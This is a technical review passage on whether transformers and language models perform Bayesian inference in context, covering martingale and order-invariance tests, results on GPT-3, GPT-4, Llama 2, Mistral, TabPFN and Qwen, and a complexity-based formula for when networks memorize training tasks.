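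The other two families are consistent with this explanation. The prompt makes up an eighth of the completed sequence in regression, but only about 6% for urns and 2% for Markov chains. In both of those families, new-task prompts at low diversity gave much the same result as prompts from training tasks. Displacement may not account for the whole mismatch in regression, though. It would leave the estimates in a tight cluster near one training vector, so it couldn't explain a wide scatter. Estimating the task from the generated examples alone would remove the displacement and show how much of the mismatch remains.

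Aswadi and colleagues argue that when the recovered distribution matches a known reference, the match is enough to validate the result, whether or not the assumptions hold. This is reasonable, since a faulty method would be unlikely to reproduce both the prior and the posterior by accident. But this check works only when the experimenters already have the right candidate. A recovered prior is most useful when it matches no candidate, but in that case its interpretation depends entirely on the assumptions.

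### What the method assumes

The simplest sufficient assumption is that the sequences the network generates are exchangeable or, for Markov chains, that they meet the conditions of Diaconis and Freedman's theorem. The ideal posterior predictive for these training data satisfies this assumption, but a trained network only approximates that predictive. Aswadi and colleagues did not check whether their networks satisfy the assumption.

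A network that ignores the order of its prompt is not necessarily exchangeable. The reversed coin rule, for example, ignores order but is not exchangeable. Mittal and colleagues studied transformers with attention masks designed to ignore prompt order by restricting which items each prediction can use, and proved that these masks do not guarantee exchangeability. Ye and Namkoong had reported large improvements from masking, but in the later experiments by Mittal and colleagues, which Namkoong co-authored, networks with order-blind masks did worse than standard ones.

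A weaker assumption is that the forecasts settle down as the network continues its own sequence. Without it, the share of heads might drift indefinitely and the histogram would depend on where the experimenter stopped. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, checked this on two small transformers trained on coins with uniform biases. For a coin, the average change that the next flip will cause in the forecast is computable exactly. If $g$ is the current forecast of heads, and $g^{(1)}$ and $g^{(0)}$ are the forecasts after one more head or tail, this drift is

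$$b=g\,g^{(1)}+(1-g)\,g^{(0)}-g.$$

An exact Bayesian has zero drift at every step. The two transformers had no information about position and so ignored order, yet they still drifted by a few millionths on average. Over 16 continuations of about 10,000 flips per network, the average size of the drift fell roughly as $k^{-1.1}$ at position $k$. The total drift stays finite if the decay exponent is greater than 1, so the forecasts should converge, but 1.1 is only slightly above that threshold. Fortini and colleagues say these checks can detect gross violations but can't certify that the conditions hold. For TabPFN, a much larger transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, sampling noise has so far made such checks inconclusive.

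Convergence also doesn't guarantee a correct posterior. One of the two networks had trained for only 600 steps, and its forecasts settled too quickly when a continuation consisted mostly of heads or mostly of tails. In those cases, the sum of the squared later changes in its forecasts was only 30% to 50% of the exact Bayesian value.

The same paper proposes a way of recovering a posterior without generating anything. It records how much each new item in a real prompt changes the forecast. If $\Delta_k$ is the change after flip $k$, the posterior for the bias is approximately Gaussian, centred on the current forecast $g_n$, with variance

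$$\frac{V_n}{n},\qquad V_n=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n k^2\Delta_k^2.$$

Under the uniform prior, the $k$-th flip changes the forecast by about $1/k$ times the prediction error. $V_n$ therefore approaches $\theta(1-\theta)$, and the formula gives the usual variance for a share of heads. On a sequence of 200 flips, the approximation was close to the exact posterior.

This avoids both long continuations and simulated inputs, but it is less useful for identifying a network's prior. It returns a Gaussian whatever the shape of the true posterior. It also requires the changes in forecasts to shrink at a steady polynomial rate, but the forecasts of a memorizing predictor with a short list settle exponentially fast.

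### A histogram without a prior

Steps 1 to 4 produce a histogram for any forecasting rule, even one that corresponds to no prior. Statisticians deliberately apply the procedure to such rules. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) uses it with general forecasting rules and notes that it is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian inference only in a special case. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) calls the resulting distribution "prior-free" because nobody specified a prior.

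A simple case is a rule that forecasts heads with probability equal to the share of heads so far. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) identifies continuing a sequence by sampling from this rule with the Bayesian bootstrap, an established method for measuring uncertainty. After three heads and a tail, the long-run share of heads varies between continuations, with density proportional to $\theta^2$ and mean 0.75. This distribution can't be a posterior from any prior that also explains the rule's earlier forecasts, even though it looks like a sensible one. After a single head, the rule forecasts another head with certainty, and after a single tail, another tail. Only priors that put all their weight on biases of 0 and 1 give those forecasts, and under such a prior three heads and a tail could never occur.

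Starting from an empty prompt does not remove the problem. The reversed rule, which is Laplace's formula with heads and tails swapped, makes tails more likely whenever heads are ahead, so the share of heads always approaches one half. The forecasts converge, and the histogram gathers around 0.5, as it would under a prior with all its weight on a fair coin. A Bayesian with that prior would forecast 0.5 after every prompt, but the reversed rule gives heads a probability of 1/3 after one head.

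The width of the histogram gives a small clue. After a long continuation of $N$ flips, the reversed rule's share of heads has a variance of about $1/(12N)$, a third of the variance for a fair coin. A more direct test is to use the histogram as a prior, apply Bayes' rule with the known likelihood, and compare the resulting forecasts with the network's. For the reversed rule, a prompt with a single flip is enough to show that the forecasts differ. For a trained network, the comparison needs prompts of many lengths, including prompts that the network would rarely generate, because its continuations reveal little about its forecasts on those prompts.

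## Which tests can the account fail whatever the prior is?

Comparing a network's forecasts with those from a recovered histogram tests one prior at a time, so a defender of the Bayesian account can respond to a failed test by proposing another prior. Other tests avoid this problem by checking whether the network's forecasts relate to each other in ways that must hold under every prior, provided the items are independent given the latent task.

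### The martingale property

Suppose a Bayesian has seen some flips of a coin and gives the next flip a probability $g$ of heads. The Bayesian now imagines that flip, drawing heads with probability $g$, and updates on the result as if it were real. The forecast may rise after an imagined head and fall after an imagined tail, but its average must still be $g$, so the drift is zero. This is the martingale property. Falck and colleagues define it for items of any kind: given the same prompt, the forecast for an item $k$ places ahead must equal the forecast for the next one,

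$$p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n}),$$

where the left-hand side averages over everything the model might generate in between.

Every Bayesian with exchangeable data has this property, whatever the prior. Each future flip has the same probability of heads once the bias is known, so the forecast for any of them is the posterior mean of the bias. An imagined flip adds no information about the coin, so averaging over its two outcomes gives back the same posterior mean.

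After three heads in four flips, Laplace's formula, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), gives a probability of 4/6, or 2/3, that the next flip is heads. Another head would raise this probability to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of these two values, weighted by their current probabilities, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3.

A rule that always gives probability 0.9 to a repeat of the last outcome forecasts heads with probability 0.9 after a head. After one imagined flip, the average forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and with more imagined flips it keeps falling towards 0.5. Under any prior over biases, the average would stay at 0.9, so no prior can make the rule a valid model of exchangeable data. The forecast after the head and the forecasts after each of the two possible next flips are enough to show this.

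### Shuffling the prompt

A predictor can have the martingale property without being Bayesian. For example, a smoothing rule might start at 0.5 and move its forecast a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. If heads come up with the probability it forecasts, its average move is zero. But the rule gives recent flips more weight than old ones. It forecasts 0.505 after a tail and then a head, and 0.495 after a head and then a tail, whereas a Bayesian with exchangeable data must give the same forecast after both. The rule therefore fails an order-invariance test, which shuffles the prompt and checks whether the forecast changes.

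The reversed rule, Laplace's formula with heads and tails swapped, passes every shuffle test but fails the martingale test. After one head, its forecast for heads is 1/3, but its average forecast after one more flip drawn from that forecast is 5/12.

For coins, these two tests together are complete. With $g^{(1)}$ and $g^{(0)}$ again standing for the forecasts after one more head or tail, zero drift means that

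$$g\,(1-g^{(1)})=(1-g)\,g^{(0)},$$

so a head followed by a tail is as likely as a tail followed by a head, which is the condition that Fortini and Petrone add to order-invariance. If a predictor meets both conditions after every prompt, swapping two neighbouring flips never changes the probability of the whole sequence. Any reordering is a series of such swaps, so the sequences are exchangeable. A predictor that passes both tests on every prompt of every length is Bayesian under some prior over biases, and a definite failure of either test rules out all such priors.

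The order test is easier to run than the martingale test, which needs a full forecast distribution from which to draw the imagined outcomes. The order test works even on a regression network that outputs a single number.

### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It applies to a series of forecasts $p$ of one fixed event, such as heads on the hundredth flip. They measure movement by the squared change in the forecast and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$. If the next forecast $p'$ equals $p$ on average, then

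$$\mathbb{E}[(p'-p)^2]=\mathbb{E}[p'^2]-p^2=p(1-p)-\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')].$$

Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A forecaster whose beliefs keep moving should also be getting more certain.

With exchangeable data, the forecast for the next flip is also the forecast for any later flip, so it can be treated as the forecast of a fixed event. For Laplace's formula after three heads in four flips, expected movement and expected uncertainty reduction are both 2/441, or about 0.0045. For the rule that expects repeats, the forecast jumps between 0.9 and 0.1. Its expected movement is 0.064 per flip, but its uncertainty is always 0.09, so the uncertainty reduction is zero.

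For a predictor without the martingale property, movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by $(1-2p)(\mathbb{E}[p']-p)$. A drift towards one half therefore appears as too much movement, and a drift towards certainty as too little. The test can't detect a drift that starts from a forecast of exactly 0.5.

The test needs only a record of forecasts, which an experimenter can collect while a model reads real data. But the equality holds only when the data come from the forecaster's own predictive distribution. In Huszár's example, a Bayesian considers only coin biases of 1/3 and 2/3, but the coin is fair. Their beliefs never settle, so they move more than the equality allows even though the Bayesian follows Bayes' rule. On real data, then, a failure may only show that the prior was wrong, and ruling out every prior requires data generated by the model itself.

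### Language models from 2020 to 2023

Falck and colleagues applied the martingale test to GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results don't describe current ones. The prompts described the likelihood, stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed, and then listed them. The models had to continue three kinds of list:

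- coin flips with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
- draws from a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean −1, 0 or 1;
- patient records in words, where a fever raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%.

For the coins and the Gaussians, they generated 200 continuations in each condition, usually half as long or twice as long as the observed list. The test would be invalid if a model could distinguish its own output from the data. GPT-4 was available only through a chat interface that marks which text the model wrote, so they requested one item at a time and moved each into the user's part of the prompt.

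Three statistics can test the account whatever the prior is. The first is the average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half, which should be zero apart from sampling noise. The second compares products of neighbouring items with products of items further apart, and detects rules such as predicting repeats. The third is the spread of the estimated latent task across continuations, which for a Bayesian should shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observed items.

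Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they continued a series of coin flips for a short length, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Models left that range more often when the continuation was twice as long as the data. When Llama 2 and Mistral continued for ten times the length of the data, their flips drifted steadily towards 1. Falck and colleagues call such changes "introspective hallucinations", because the forecast changes although the model has received no new information.

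The other data produced clearer failures. When the Gaussian mean was −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed even on short continuations, although models often passed when the mean was 0. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the Bayesian reference.

In the coin experiments, the spread for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the right rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models with instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests), had the worst results overall. This tuning does not simply minimise log loss on text, so the argument that low loss produces Bayesian forecasts doesn't cover it.

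Falck and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences with uniformly distributed biases. It then came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the checks.

### How much the reference prior matters

To judge whether a statistic was too large, the experimenters needed to know how much it would vary by chance, so they simulated an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior, Beta(1,1). They report that the interval for the half-against-half comparison hardly depended on this choice of prior, changing by only about $10^{-4}$ when they instead used Beta(1,11), which favours low biases.

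The account can fail a test that compares the share of heads in the two halves of a continuation, whatever the prior is, because the expected difference is zero under every prior. After 25 heads in 50 flips, the forecast is 0.50 under the uniform prior and 26/62, or 0.42, under Beta(1,11), but under each prior the expected share of heads is the same in both halves. The prior affects only the width of the interval, through the posterior average of $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0.245 under the uniform prior and 0.240 under Beta(1,11). For 200 continuations of 25 flips, the 95% interval extends about 0.027 on either side of zero under both priors, and the two half-widths differ by about 0.0003.

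The spread statistic depends more on the prior. Its expected value relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which posteriors from different priors become nearly the same Gaussian given enough data. The theorem requires a prior that spreads its weight smoothly around the true bias, which the training-task prior does not do. A network that had identified the right coin from a short list would have a spread about 18% narrower than the reference on the shorter continuations, even if it followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

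Falck and colleagues argue informally that an unusual prior would not explain GPT-3.5's results either. The model's spread was too small after a few flips, which suggests a strong prior concentrated near the true bias, but too large after many flips, which contradicts such a prior.

GPT-3.5 also failed a simpler test in the Gaussian experiment, where it was the only model to pass the martingale checks. Under the correct likelihood, the variance of a forecast is 1 plus the posterior variance of the mean, so it can't be below 1 under any prior. The variance of GPT-3.5's samples was 0.711, with a 95% interval from 0.680 to 0.742. This rules out every prior over the mean, but the account could still hold if the model used a smaller noise variance than the prompt stated.

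### When small errors add up

A trained model only approximates the Bayesian forecast, and its errors accumulate over a long continuation. Falck and colleagues make this point themselves. If the model has a 1% chance of going off course at each generated item, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 items and 63% over 100. They therefore gave most weight to short continuations and removed outlying ones. Accumulated error makes the coin results compatible with an approximately Bayesian model, but the failures on short Gaussian lists are harder to explain this way.

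Calling a model "approximately Bayesian" requires a standard for how much error is acceptable. Falck and colleagues propose one based on what the forecasts should reveal about the latent task. After $n$ coin flips, the posterior variance of the coin's bias is about $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. Errors in the correlations between generated items must be small compared with $1/n$, so a longer prompt requires a more accurate model. Larger errors would obscure the uncertainty that the continuations are supposed to measure.

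Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026) also looked for accumulated drift in TabPFN, the transformer for tables. Their paper, *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*, is an earlier version of their paper on transformers trained on coins. They gave TabPFN 25 rows of data and let it label 1,000 more. Each row had one of four input values and a yes-or-no label, so they could compute the average change from the next row exactly by trying all eight possible rows. They repeated this 100 times.

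The average size of the drift fell as a power of the table's length, with an exponent of 0.87 when TabPFN averaged eight versions of each forecast and 0.73 when it averaged sixteen. Both exponents are below 1, the threshold for a finite total drift, so TabPFN appears to fail the test. Fortini and colleagues regard the result as inconclusive, because late in the table the drift was close to the limits of numerical precision. A constant level of numerical error would lower the exponent. They saw this effect in the later version of the paper, when they added small noise of constant size to an exact Bayesian rule for coins and measured an exponent of about zero. They also cite a simulation by Nagler and Rügamer in which TabPFN seemed to violate the martingale property, but note that its settings are not fully specified.

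TabPFN ignores the order of its rows by design, so shuffling them can't reveal a departure from Bayesian behaviour. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) checked its forecasts for a weaker version of the martingale property and saw signs that they violate even that. They still used TabPFN's continuations to compute uncertainty intervals, which contained the true value about as often as they should. This coverage makes the intervals useful, but a method can achieve it without being Bayesian with respect to any prior.

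*Position* (2025), a paper on networks like TabPFN that train on data from a chosen prior, describes a small violation of another kind. The average standard deviation of the forecasts fell slightly over the first few generated items and then stabilised. This fall counts against the martingale property only if the paper means the standard deviation of the averaged forecast, because an exact Bayesian's individual forecasts also become sharper on average as generated items accumulate.

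A drift is easiest to judge against the changes still to come in the model's forecasts. In Fortini and colleagues' two transformers trained on coin flips, the drift was only a few millionths per flip. But for the network trained for 600 steps, the square of the total drift after flip 2,000 was about 64% of the sum of the squared changes in its forecasts. A drift that looks negligible at each flip can therefore add up to almost as much as the network has left to learn. For the network trained for 50,000 steps, the ratio was only about 0.5%.

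### The cost of depending on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact tests and measure how much worse their predictions are as a result. Their unit is the extra log loss, in bits per item, compared with a Bayesian predictor. For data with no meaningful order, they split the average extra loss into two parts:

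$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{order}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q_{\text{order}})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J.$$

Here $b$ is the Bayesian forecast, $q_{\text{order}}$ is the model's forecast for one ordering of the prompt, and $\bar q$ is the average of its forecasts over orderings. The term $J$ is never negative and measures the loss added by using a single ordering instead of the average. It is zero if shuffling never changes the forecast.

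They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, on prompts of 256 coin flips. The extra loss was 0.020 bits per flip for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter model. When the forecasts were averaged over orderings of the flips, the extra loss was about a tenth as large, at 0.002 and 0.001 bits. Most of the error therefore came from the order of the flips. The title includes "in expectation" because the average over orderings is close to Bayesian, although the forecast for any one ordering need not be.

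Chlon and colleagues traced this sensitivity to positional encoding, the part of a transformer's input that marks each item's position. In small transformers trained on coin flips without this encoding, shuffling the flips changed nothing beyond rounding error. With any of four standard encodings, the variance across orderings was at least ten million times larger, though still no more than about $10^{-6}$.

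A loss of 0.02 bits is not small by the standard that Falck and colleagues propose. The smaller Qwen model's forecasts differed from the Bayesian ones by about four percentage points on average, while a Bayesian's remaining uncertainty about a coin's bias after 256 flips is only about three points. The choice of prior matters far less after that many flips. Laplace's formula, which adds one head and one tail, and the reference used by Chlon and colleagues, which adds half of each, differ by at most 0.2 points.

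The prior matters more for short prompts. After four flips, the averaged forecasts were much closer to the Bayesian reference than to the raw share of heads. They were only slightly closer to the reference than to Laplace's formula, which is also Bayesian, with a uniform prior. These comparisons are therefore evidence against one simple non-Bayesian rule, forecasting the raw share of heads, but they barely distinguish between the two priors.

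Chlon and colleagues measure the distance between a model's predictions and those of a predictor with a declared prior. A small distance supports the claim that the model predicts almost as well as that predictor on the sequences they tested. But the model's failure on the order test still rules out an exact match with any prior over biases.

### If the order of the flips might matter

Language models have presumably read many strings of zeros and ones that did not come from coins, including alternating patterns, computer code and sequences people made up. A model might therefore give some weight to hypotheses under which the order of a list is informative. A Bayesian with such hypotheses can violate the martingale property. For example, under the rule that expects repeats, if each outcome repeats the last one with probability 0.9, then after a head the correct forecast for heads is 0.9 on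 the next flip and 0.82 on the one after.

Xie and colleagues' original account of in-context learning also assumes that order matters within a document. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this account does not strictly match the hypothesis they test, so their results don't refute it directly. Their prompts stated that the flips were independent, which should have left little weight on other hypotheses. But a model trained to continue text may treat that statement as just more text, which could be false.

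This reply enlarges the latent space from coin biases to whole processes. If every process is allowed, a theorist can make any set of forecasts Bayesian, as the construction with one latent task per sequence showed. The reply is therefore testable only if it limits which processes are allowed.

Markov chains are a natural limit, because they allow each flip to depend on the one before. The condition that Aswadi and colleagues use for such chains requires HHTHT and HTHHT to have the same probability, because both start with a head and contain one HH, two HT and one TH. The rule that expects repeats passes this test, but the smoothing rule still fails because it assigns them probabilities of 0.02493 and 0.02485.

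Two-state Markov chains also don't plausibly explain the long drift in Llama 2 and Mistral. In such a chain, the influence of the last observed flip fades by a constant factor at each step. For that influence to last hundreds of flips, the chain would have to switch between heads and tails only about once in 200 flips. A hundred flips of a fair coin contain about 50 switches, so a Bayesian who had seen them would give practically no weight to a chain that switches so rarely. A defender of the account would need a different hypothesis, such as a coin whose bias rises with time, and a reason why the model gives it so much weight after a list with no visible trend.

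The account can fail one test even if every process is allowed. An experimenter could ask a model directly for the probability that the hundredth flip will be heads, then ask again as the list grows. If the model generates the flips, its answers must have the martingale property under any prior and any likelihood, because they all concern the same event. They must also match the share of the model's continuations in which that flip is heads. But the test assumes that the stated probabilities and the generated flips come from the same beliefs, and a defender of the account could argue that only the generated flips are Bayesian.

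## Can a theory of training say in advance which prior a model will have?

The Bayesian account would be much stronger if it could predict a network's prior before the network is tested. It would have to derive the prior from facts about training, such as the list of tasks, the number of steps and the size of the network. The most developed attempt treats training itself as Bayesian inference, with the training sequences as evidence about the distribution of tasks and the network's prior as the conclusion reached so far.

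### Two Bayesians who disagree

Treating training as inference doesn't determine the prior, because the learner must start with some beliefs about priors. Suppose a learner sees regression sequences, each long enough to reveal its task vector, and is certain that every sequence gets a fresh vector from a Gaussian. It only has to estimate the Gaussian's mean and spread, so it goes on using ridge regression even if the same few vectors come up thousands of times.

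The other learner allows for repeats. Its beliefs take the form of a Dirichlet process, a standard probability distribution over distributions, with a parameter $a$ called the concentration. After $n$ sequences, it expects a new vector from the Gaussian with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+n},$$

and otherwise expects one of the earlier vectors again, in proportion to how often each has occurred. With a concentration of 100, it gives a new task about 1% of the weight after 10,000 sequences and 0.01% after a million. On a finite list, its prior approaches the training-task prior.

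The two learners can give very different answers to the same prompt. When the list has two tasks, $w=+1$ and $w=-1$, a prompt of 16 examples with $x=1$ and $y=0.5$ favours a new Gaussian task over the listed ones by about 650 to 1. The Gaussian learner estimates $w$ at 0.49 however long it has trained. The Dirichlet learner's prior odds against a new task are 100 to 1 after 10,000 training sequences, so the prompt outweighs its prior and it estimates 0.56. After a million sequences, the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 against, and it estimates 0.97.

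Both learners apply Bayes' rule to tasks and to priors, but one eventually memorizes and the other never does. We therefore can't predict anything from a learner being "Bayesian about priors" until we specify its initial beliefs.

### A formula for the weight on memorizing

Wurgaft and colleagues specify them for transformers. They work in the tradition of rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under stated limits on the learner. Their learner considers only two hypotheses, the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor, and the network's forecast is a weighted average of the two:

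$$h=p\,h_{\text{mem}}+(1-p)\,h_{\text{gen}},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

The number $\eta$ is the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor. At zero the two predictors have equal weight, and at 2 the memorizing predictor has 88%. For a network trained for $N$ steps on $M$ tasks, the formula is

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

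The first term measures evidence. $\Delta L(M)$ is how much memorizing lowers the average loss on sequences from the training tasks. For an ideal Bayesian, this evidence would grow in proportion to the number of sequences. Networks learn less efficiently, and the gap between their loss and its floor typically shrinks as a power law, $A/N^{\alpha}$. Wurgaft and colleagues add up this excess loss over training and use the total to estimate how many sequences the network has effectively learned from. This estimate grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four times as many steps would provide only twice the evidence.

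The term after the minus sign is a prior over predictors that favours simple ones. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and a classical "universal" prior gives each predictor a weight of $2^{-K}$. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the experimenters substituted a compressed file size. They bundled the Python code for each predictor with any arrays it needed, ran four compression programs on the bundle, and used the size of the smallest resulting file. The memorizing predictor's bundle includes the list of tasks, so its size grows with $M$.

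The formula has three fitted parameters:

- $\alpha$ sets how far the evidence lags behind the number of training steps.
- $\beta$ converts file size into the cost of a predictor for a transformer.
- $\gamma$ sets the scale of the evidence relative to that cost.

The value of $\beta$ matters greatly. A list of 1,024 vectors, each with eight 32-bit numbers, takes up 262,144 bits. To overcome the penalty for that many bits, the memorizing predictor would need about 180,000 units of log-odds if $\beta$ were 1, but only about 355 if $\beta$ were 0.5.

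Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The evidence keeps growing while the complexity stays fixed, so memorizing eventually wins. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the step at which the weights are equal:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The predicted time to memorization grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks because a longer list takes more space to store and reduces the loss by less, and because the exponent is greater than 1.

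### How well the formula fits

They tested the formula on small transformers with three kinds of task: urns, linear regression and classification. In the classification task, the network sees labelled items and must label a noisy version of one of them. For each combination of prompt length, task dimension and network width, they trained 11 networks on lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. The results for each combination form a map, with training steps along one axis and the number of tasks along the other. They fitted the three parameters to each of the 72 maps.

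| | Regression | Urns | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the networks' forecasts | $R^2$ of 0.97 | Rank correlation of 0.97 | Agreement of 0.92 |
| Correlation between predicted weight $p$ and relative distance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Relative distance, described earlier, is 0 for a network identical to the generalizing predictor and 1 for one identical to the memorizing predictor. The experimenters did not fit the parameters to this distance, though they computed it from the same networks' forecasts.

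The formula describes a lot of behaviour with only three parameters. An earlier method fitted a separate weight for every combination of training step and list length, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of these maps. All three parameters seem necessary. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicts memorization much too soon, and without $\beta$, it penalizes long lists far more than the transformers do. The fitted $\beta$ also fell exponentially as the networks' feed-forward layers got wider, which matches the experimenters' finding that wider networks memorize more.

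The timing prediction was fairly accurate on urns. The step at which relative distance passed one half grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. To observe this crossing on longer task lists, the experimenters trained one network for 2 million steps on 256 tasks and another for 10 million steps on 512. For the last two points, the crossing came later than the formula predicted.

### What the held-out conditions test

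For each fit, Wurgaft and colleagues used 80% of the combinations of training step and list length and held out the other 20% for validation. The formula also matched the networks' forecasts on the held-out combinations, which is good evidence that the three parameters capture a pattern instead of just matching the fitted points. But the held-out combinations come from the same maps, with the same architecture and the same kind of task, so this result leaves several other objections unanswered.

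The experimenters chose the two candidate predictors after seeing that networks moved between them. The choice isn't arbitrary, since each predictor is optimal for a distribution the experimenters defined. Still, the formula can't predict a prior outside this pair, such as the wider prior that might describe networks trained on part of a sphere. It also leaves out the earliest stage of training, when the networks resemble neither predictor. The cut-off for that stage is a heuristic based on how well the best mixture of the two predictors fits the network.

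The refitting limits what anyone can predict before training. $\Delta L$ and the file sizes are available in advance, but $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have to be fitted to trained networks. Someone with a new architecture would have to train several networks before using the formula to predict when another would memorize. The relation between $\beta$ and width might remove part of this dependence, if it held for widths not used to find it. The derivation is also loose, because it makes $\gamma$ inversely proportional to a predictor's loss, which can vary with the number of tasks. The fit nevertheless uses one value of $\gamma$ for the whole map.

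File size is also a doubtful measure of how simple a predictor is for a transformer. In three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items, the compressed code for the memorizing and generalizing predictors was about the same size, yet the transformers strongly favoured memorizing short lists. The experimenters got a good fit by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those conditions only, but nothing in the theory determines that factor. They say a crucial limitation is that they assume a simple relation between file size and a predictor's complexity for a transformer.

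The evaluation prompts came from training tasks, on which the two predictors often agree. After 16 examples with $x=1$ and $y=1$, the memorizing predictor estimates $w$ at 1.00 and ridge regression at 0.98, so any mixture of them would closely match a network that followed either. This agreement makes a high $R^2$ easier to achieve. The correlation with relative distance is more convincing, because relative distance is scaled by the gap between the two predictors.

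The formula also doesn't fit the networks mentioned earlier that levelled off before reaching the memorizing predictor. It predicts that the weight $p$ will approach 1 whenever memorizing gives a lower loss. Because the formula contains no learning rate, it can't predict which networks will level off or when lowering the learning rate will prevent it.

### A weight that ignores the prompt

The formula also bears on whether a network has a prior at all, because the weight $p$ depends on the training steps and the number of tasks but not on the prompt. A Bayesian whose prior was half list and half Gaussian would revise those shares as examples came in. In the example with $y=0.5$, this Bayesian would favour a new task by 650 to 1 and estimate $w$ at 0.49. A fixed average with equal weights gives 0.75, and a longer prompt would not correct that estimate.

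The fixed average can also fail the martingale test. Suppose a network gives equal weight to the two coin predictors from the start of this report, one with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and the other with a uniform prior. After ten heads, its forecast is the average of 0.800 and 0.917, or 0.858. If we draw the next flip from that forecast, the expected new forecast is 0.856. The change is small, but under any prior over biases it would be zero.

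When the formula puts substantial weight on both predictors, the network it describes is not Bayesian with respect to any single prior. "Bayesian" then describes how training sets the weights, while the network responds to a prompt with a blend of two Bayesian forecasts. Someone could reply that a single prompt adds almost nothing to the evidence from thousands of training steps. That may be a reasonable account of how training selects a predictor, but anyone who relies on it has to give up the claim that one prior explains the forecasts at every prompt length.

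Prompts from new tasks would show whether networks revise the weights, because networks that do would respond to them clearly differently from networks that don't. Wurgaft and colleagues call testing such prompts an important extension of their work. One hint that the weights change within a prompt is that Aswadi and colleagues interpreted their urn networks as closer to the memorizing predictor early in a sequence.

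### Other sources of simplicity

Carroll and colleagues explain temporary generalization by a similar trade-off, but measure complexity in the network's weights. They use singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian inference in models where many settings of the weights compute the same function. After $n$ training sequences, the log-odds of the memorizing solution against ridge regression are approximately

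$$n\,(\ell_{\text{ridge}}-\ell_{\text{mem}})-(\lambda_{\text{mem}}-\lambda_{\text{ridge}})\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ is an effective number of parameters, which they estimate from how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly. If memorizing saved 0.001 per sequence and had a $\lambda$ higher by 50, it would win after about 670,000 sequences. If it saved a tenth as much, it would need about 8 million, or 12 times as many.

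Their measurements partly support this explanation. Memorizing reduced the loss by less as the list of tasks grew, and the estimated complexity of memorizing networks rose past that of ridge regression at about the list length where temporary generalization began. But the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, although memorizing a longer list should take a more complex network. They suspect that these networks only approximate the memorizing predictor.

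The theory's predictions are qualitative, because $\lambda$ depends on the architecture and Carroll and colleagues could measure it only in trained networks. The theory also describes a Bayesian posterior over weights, whereas gradient descent follows one path through them. They acknowledge this gap and conclude that loss and complexity seem to be major factors in training, but that the exact principle is unknown.

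*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, by Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), finds that the training loss favours simplicity. Suppose someone transmits a sequence item by item, encoding each item with the forecast made from the items before it. The total length in bits, called the prequential code length, is the sum of the log losses. Three heads in a row take 2.00 bits under the uniform prior and 1.94 under the two-point prior. To keep the total short, a network has to forecast well after only a few items, which favours simple models of the prompt.

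To test this, they trained one set of transformers to predict new examples and another to predict examples that had already appeared in the prompt. The first set generalized better from short prompts, but the difference disappeared on long ones. Their theory gives no guarantee for unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, did worse on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind than a baseline that used only the frequencies of the answers.

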